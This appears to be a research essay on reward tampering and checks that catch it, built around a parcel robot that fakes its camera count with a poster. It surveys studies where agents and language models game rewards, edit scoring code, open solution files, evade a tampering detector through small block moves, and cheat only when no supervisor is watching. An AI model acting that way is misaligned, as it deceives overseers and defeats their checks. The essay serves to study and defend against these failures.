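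Several readers objected that a lion attack is much worse than a fright, so reward would teach the visual system to recognise lions. Alexander replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. Seeing a green arrow feels good, seeing a red one feels bad, and nothing later depends on seeing the colour correctly. The investor still doesn't begin to see red arrows as green. This is a good reason to doubt that long-run reward keeps vision accurate. But Alexander allows that reward might train only the broad principles of vision, and that misreading the arrow would require changes that made vision worse in general.

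Byrnes's explanation needs only a biased choice of evidence. If Alexander is right, two people who paid equal attention to the same evidence could still reach different beliefs because they wanted different things. Neither essay reports an experiment that tests this.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, gives a mathematical model in which desires affect beliefs after the evidence has arrived. The person first uses Bayes' rule, unconsciously, to find the probability $P(H \mid O)$ of each hypothesis $H$ given an observation $O$. The person then adopts the belief $A$ with the highest value,

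$$V(A) = \sum_H P(H \mid O)\, V(A, H),$$

where $V(A,H)$ is the benefit of believing $A$ when $H$ is true. In one of Rigoli's examples, a hypothesis has a probability of 0.2, and believing it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. The value of believing it is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$. If believing the alternative is worth only 2, the person adopts a belief that their own inference makes just 20% likely. The first stage is perfectly accurate, but a later stage selects by reward. An AI with a protected world-model could fail in the same way if another part of it decided which forecasts to act on or report.

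The evidence for Rigoli's model is limited. Studies of whether people think desirable events are more likely have had mixed results, which is consistent with the model, since it doesn't predict such a bias. It does predict an effect when one mistake is worse than another. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2009), participants estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. Their estimates were higher when the child's father could hear them and put up a fence. But the participants may have exaggerated the danger to get the fence built, so the result could reflect what they chose to report more than what they believed.

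### How reward still gets in

Reward still determines which data the world-model learns from, even when its gradients are blocked. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that explored for 24 kinds of internal reward, such as a reward for surprise. The gradients from these rewards never reached the world-models, so each reward could affect a model only through where the agent went. The choice of reward still made a large difference in Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools. Without practising the game's real tasks, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on them, while many others did no better than agents that had explored at random.

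The best agent then practised the real tasks for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, fewer than the 5.5 million the best agent used in total. Exploration therefore reduced the practice needed with task reward, but not the total experience needed.

Engineers could prevent the agent from choosing its own data, but Byrnes argues that this would severely limit it. An AI is unlikely to do innovative science if it can't direct its attention to the most useful information, but being able to do so leaves it open to motivated reasoning. The argument is persuasive that reward will have some influence, but not that the influence has to be large. Random actions and corrected weights can reduce it, and Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to learn habits that counteract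 it.

The choice of data also affects how a small model uses its capacity, so reward can cause errors in a world-model even when no reward gradient reaches it. Suppose the parcel robot's gripper lifts 90% of light parcels and 40% of heavy ones, but its model has room for only one success rate. If the robot handles both kinds equally often, the best fit is 65%. If light parcels bring more reward and the robot picks them 95% of the time, the best fit is 87.5%, which is nearly right for light parcels but far too high for heavy ones.

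Finally, engineers reintroduce selection by reward whenever they compare finished agents by how much reward they collect. Keller and colleagues judge their world-models by the returns agents achieve with them, and on that basis recommend rewarding curiosity and training the model to reconstruct its observations. This is reasonable in a game where the score is accurate. For the parcel robot, ranking by the camera's count would favour any training method that tended to produce the deluded model, even if every model had learned only from prediction error.

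### Treating reward as evidence

Even complete separation wouldn't stop the accurate exploiter, whose world-model is right but whose planner aims for a high count.

However, a planner in a separated design doesn't have to aim for the reward signal. Byrnes points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the part that learns values changes only when reward differs from its prediction. If the robot has already learned that parcels in the bin predict its reward, finding out that a camera produces the reward causes no prediction error, so the robot can go on valuing parcels. But if it once held up a poster by accident, it would receive a reward of 10 where it expected 0 and might start to value posters.

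Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose a more deliberate solution in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent tries to maximise a utility function it doesn't know, and treats reward as evidence about that function.

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose an operator gives the robot a reward of 10 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the operator wants a full bin and a 10% chance that the operator wants an empty one. If it leaves the bin empty and overwrites its reward with 10, it will conclude that the operator wanted an empty bin. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind values every action at its expected reward, so it has the same reason to tamper with its reward as an ordinary reward-seeking agent.

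They therefore add a constraint. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ the probability that $s$ is really worth $r$, according to the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to.

| Action | Chance of receiving 10 | Chance that the result is worth 10 | Value without the constraint | Allowed? |
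|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the bin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| Leave the bin empty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| Leave the bin empty and overwrite the reward with 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | No |

With the constraint, the robot fills the bin. It can still learn from the result, since a reward of 0 would convince it that the operator wanted an empty bin. But it can't take an action that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. If it fills the bin, its belief that the operator wants a full one will rise to 1 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0 with probability 0.1, which averages to the 0.9 it started with. Overwriting the reward would lower that belief to 0 every time, so the constraint rules it out.

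The proof that the agent has no incentive to tamper relies on several assumptions:

- The two probabilities agree in every state where nobody has tampered with the reward.
- The agent always has at least one allowed action.
- The reward stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.
- The agent takes one action and receives one reward.

Designers would have to make the first assumption true. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out $C$ from a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering. In their simulation, which had ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. Under most settings, the value learner could then choose only states without tampering. An ordinary reward-seeking agent, which could also choose exactly which state to reach, always went to one where the reward was fixed at its maximum. How to extend the method to long tasks and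 how closely the two probabilities need to agree remained open.

The constraint also depends on the world-model being right about which state an action leads to. The deluded model predicts that holding up the poster will produce a full bin. The robot therefore calculates a 0.9 chance of receiving 10 and a 0.9 chance that the result is worth 10. Because these probabilities are equal, the constraint allows it to hold up the poster. Both probabilities come from the robot, so somebody would have to look into the bin to discover the mistake.

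## Which outside checks can catch corrupted evidence?

To test the deluded model, engineers need a way to check the bin that the robot's policy can't affect, such as a scale under the bin or a person who looks inside. Camera frames that they kept away from the model can miss the problem, because the robot can cover the camera. If the robot was holding up the poster when the camera took those frames, they show a full bin, just as the model predicted. A held-out evaluator is a judge or measurement that the policy can't affect and that nobody used to build the model.

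### Learning from a corrupt reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied when an agent can learn the intended reward without such a route. In their formal model, each state $s$ has an intended reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the observed reward,

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

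In a state without corruption, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the intended reward is. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less total intended reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment would.

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world, with intended reward $\dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C_s(x)$, with a mirror world where these are $1-\dot R(s)$ and $C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward is the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way. But its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per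 step, so it can't do well in both.

In the parcel robot's mirror world, the designers want an empty bin. The camera's count is misleading during ordinary work and correct when the poster is up. The robot's observations can't rule out this world, so somebody has to supply an assumption about the channel.

Assuming that few states are corrupt isn't enough. Suppose an agent knows that at most 2 of 100 states are corrupt and that many states have a high intended reward. It treats observed reward as evidence about the intended reward, instead of as its goal. Everitt and colleagues show that it can still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step, as much as an ordinary reward-seeking agent. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best, and that state may be corrupt. For the same reason, Everitt and Hutter's value learner needed a few states that its designers knew to be free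 of tampering.

### Reports from other states

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward observed in a corrupt state is too high, the agent has no other observation to check it against. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states.

Suppose a supervisor repeatedly picks one of three situations at random, regardless of which one the robot is in, and shows that situation's score on a screen. The robot reads the screen with its camera. When the poster is up, it covers the lens, so every score looks like a 10.

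| Where the robot is | Score it reads for a full bin | Score it reads for an empty bin | Score it reads for holding up the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a full bin | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At an empty bin | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding up the poster | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Majority | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary feedback, the robot would get only the score for its current situation, which is 10 at the full bin, 0 at the empty one and 10 behind the poster. The poster would look as good as a full bin. With decoupled feedback, two of the three reports give the poster a score of 0. If the robot knows that at most one situation is corrupt, it can conclude that the report that disagrees comes from the corrupt one.

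In general, let $q$ be the largest possible number of corrupt states. The agent can learn every state's intended reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, the correct reports always outnumber the false ones. The example has $q=1$ and three observers, which is just enough. The agent may take a long time to learn the rewards, because the bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to cross the environment.

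The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report is about. If the supervisor believed that posters were as good as parcels, every report would contain the same mistake and the majority would be wrong. Careful laboratory evaluations can meet the theorem's conditions, and so can stories, because they can describe any situation. Watching a person work is less reliable, because each action only gives information about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources.

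Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation when no cross-check is available. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the options whose observed reward is above some level, instead of taking the highest. They tested this on a small grid where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and several good tiles were worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward of 0.01. The quantilising agents observed about the same reward, but their average intended reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, and results varied widely between runs.

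A selector could use this method on world-models. If it picked at random among the parcel robot's three models, which all earn an observed reward of at least 8, the robot would bin 5.3 parcels on average, compared with 0 under the highest-scoring model. However, the method relies on good options being much more common than corrupt ones.

### Grading one action while taking another

The supervisor in the last example scored whole situations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the idea to single actions. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term effects into account. The agent therefore aims only for a high rating now and doesn't plan for later ones. At each step:

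1. The policy draws an action, and the agent carries it out.
2. The same policy independently draws a second action, which the agent only asks about.
3. The supervisor rates the second action. The agent's first action may alter the rating before it arrives.
4. Training uses the rating to adjust the probability of the second action.

Suppose the parcel robot bins a parcel half the time and holds up the poster half the time. The supervisor gives binning a 1 and the poster a 0, but holding up the poster adds 10 to whichever rating arrives next.

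| Which action the supervisor rates | Average rating for binning | Average rating for the poster |
|---|---|---|
| The one the robot took | 1 | 10 |
| One drawn separately | 6 | 5 |

When the robot asks about a separate action, tampering inflates both averages by 5, so binning keeps its lead of 1. To state this for any policy $\pi$, let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's rating of action $k$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

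$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes $k$ more likely. We can separate $c$ from the rest because the two draws are independent. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1. Tampering therefore makes the updates noisier but doesn't push them in any particular direction.

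Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room. The agent collects small apples and can unlock a door to reach a large one. The simulator stores each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed rating or reward was ever off by more than 10.

| What the agent learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
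|---|---|---|
| Reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a channel it can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

With a policy gradient method (the family that includes REINFORCE), decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing from it and presumably knocked the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval itself, before any decoupling. An agent that doesn't plan for later ratings has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it still tampers with any it happens to pass.

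The approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true reward, so these agents had an almost perfect supervisor. A person would make more mistakes and may find it hard to rate actions that nobody takes. The proof also fails if tampering can target particular questions. If the poster added 10 only to ratings of the poster, the average rating would be 1 for binning and 5 for the poster.

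*MONA* uses approval without the second draw, and also requires that approval not depend on what the action led to. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass. It got a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests, so someone choosing by measured reward alone would have kept the worse model.

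### Scores the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used hidden scores like this to study tampering. Each of its small simulated worlds has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in two worlds. In the first, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each tomato that looks watered, while a performance function counts the tomatoes that really are watered. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. In the second, a boat earns reward for entering marked tiles in the right direction, and the performance function measures its progress around the track. Both algorithms learned to wear the bucket and to move the boat back and forth over a single tile,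 which earned them high rewards but low performance scores.

This method can reveal a trick that nobody foresaw, as long as the trick lowers real performance. But someone must be able to calculate real performance, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. Leike and colleagues also note that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant shortcuts in a simulated file system that language models can access while playing text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The shortcuts include a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, and the opponent's private instructions. Software records whenever a model uses one, so nobody has to read the transcripts and judge what happened. Engineers could do the same for the parcel robot by leaving a poster near the bin with a tag that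 records when the robot picks it up.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, which are no longer the newest, on 21 games. Averaged over four kinds of shortcut, the models used one in 17% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models that avoided one kind of shortcut did not reliably avoid others. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. In further tests, five models usually cheated more on harder games, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

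The records reliably show that a model used a shortcut, but not why. The instructions for the main comparison didn't forbid reading other files, so a model might have opened one while exploring, and a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. The method also detects only planted shortcuts.

### A gate or a weighted sum?

The engineers of the parcel robot now have two numbers for each model. One is the camera's count. The other is the total log score on the 20 readings from the scale under the bin, including 5 that they took with the poster up. They can combine the two in several ways:

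- **Reward alone.** Keep the model with the highest count and ignore the scale.
- **Accuracy as a gate.** Discard every model whose log score is below a threshold, then keep the one with the highest count among the rest.
- **A weighted sum.** Keep the model with the highest value of count $+\ \lambda\ \times$ log score, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the engineers choose.

The threshold has to allow for bad luck. A model that correctly gives each reading a probability of 0.9 will mispredict 2 of 20 on average, and 4 mispredictions would bring its score down to −10.9. With a threshold of −12, such a model passes about 96% of the time. The deluded model fails because it loses 15 nats on the poster readings alone.

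| World-model | Camera's count | Log score on the scale | Gate at −12 | Sum, $\lambda=0.1$ | Sum, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | −2.11 | Passes | 7.79 | 5.89 |
| Wrong lights | 8 | −2.11 | Passes | 7.79 | 5.89 |
| Deluded | 10 | −16.56 | Fails | 8.34 | −6.56 |

Selecting by reward alone keeps the deluded model, and so does the weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.1$. The gate and the weighted sum with $\lambda = 1$ reject it and leave the other two models tied. The tie is harmless for this task.

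The weighted sum rejects the deluded model only if $\lambda$ is above 0.14. This threshold depends on how much reward tampering brings, which the engineers may not know in advance. If the poster showed 100 parcels and the camera counted them all, $\lambda$ would have to be above 6.4. In a weighted sum, enough false reward can make up for any finite loss of accuracy, unless the engineers cap the reward. A gate rejects any model that fails its test, however much reward the model brings. Boeken and colleagues gave their proper score a small weight, which works when the robot can't fake the reward, but here the weighted sum selects the deluded model if the weight is small.

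When no candidate is true, a gate can reject the more useful model. In the betting example, a strict gate would discard the 0.95 model and keep the 0.49 model, so the bettor would turn down a profitable bet. A gate also treats every model above the threshold as equally accurate, so a model that barely passes can be chosen over a more accurate one because it earns more reward.

None of these rules stops the accurate exploiter. It uses the true model, so its log score is −2.11, but its planner aims at the camera's count, so it holds up the poster and gets a reward of 10. It passes the gate and then wins on reward, and it also wins under the weighted sum, with 9.79 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7.89 for $\lambda = 1$. A higher weight can't change this, because the exploiter is as accurate as the true model.

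The engineers therefore have to check the outcome as well as the predictions. If they use the scale's weight readings to count the parcels in the bin after each run, the count is 8 for the true model and the one with the wrong lights, and 0 for the deluded model and the accurate exploiter. Ranking the models by this count rejects both kinds of tampering even without the gate. The gate is still useful for catching models that get a good outcome for the wrong reasons, such as the one whose 10 cm error in the bin's position cancelled out a bug in the planner.

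### When the evaluator becomes the target

If the scale works well, the engineers may want to use its reading as the reward. The robot could then increase its reward by distorting the reading, perhaps by leaning on the bin.

Uesato and colleagues saw this happen to a tampering detector. They trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode in which an agent trained without the detector tampered. Then they trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged tampering. This agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. It tampered in 84% of episodes overall, slightly more than the agent trained without the detector.

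Engineers can avoid training agents against the detector by using it only to decide which agents to release. But as with any reused held-out data, the more often they consult the detector, the weaker the evidence from a good result. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models improve the software around an AI agent, limits this problem. Each validation check uses one of a fixed number of attempts, and the final evaluation starts only after the choice is frozen and gives the model no feedback.

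An evaluator can also share the model's blind spots. The scale can't distinguish parcels from bricks, so a model that makes the same mistake would pass. Adding more scales wouldn't help, but having a person look into the bin would. But people can be fooled too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) leaves examples of tampering out of its trusted data partly because labelling them would require another measurement, which a capable system might also fool.

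Protecting the evaluator means stopping the agent both from altering it and from reading its answers. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) let small language models edit machine-learning programs in a folder that also held the scoring code. The models tampered with that code in half of the episodes. When a protected copy outside the folder did the scoring, no tampering succeeded, though runs took 25% to 31% longer. A scripted attacker could still train on the test data until Atinafu and Cohen blocked access to that too.

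Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, go further, because grading a program usually means running it, which lets the program interfere with its own test. Their system runs the agent's code in one environment and keeps the expected answers in another, where a trusted grader compares them with the code's output. They converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design, and its verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. The system also blocked 75% of attempts to cheat by agents that could read the grading code but not the answers. Most of the other attempts to cheat succeeded because the original tests were too weak, which isolation can't fix.

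A check's timing can matter as much as its location. In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. If the parcel robot can tell when somebody is about to read the scale, it can fill the bin for the reading and hold up the poster the rest of the time. The engineers should therefore read the scale at random times and give the robot no sign of it.
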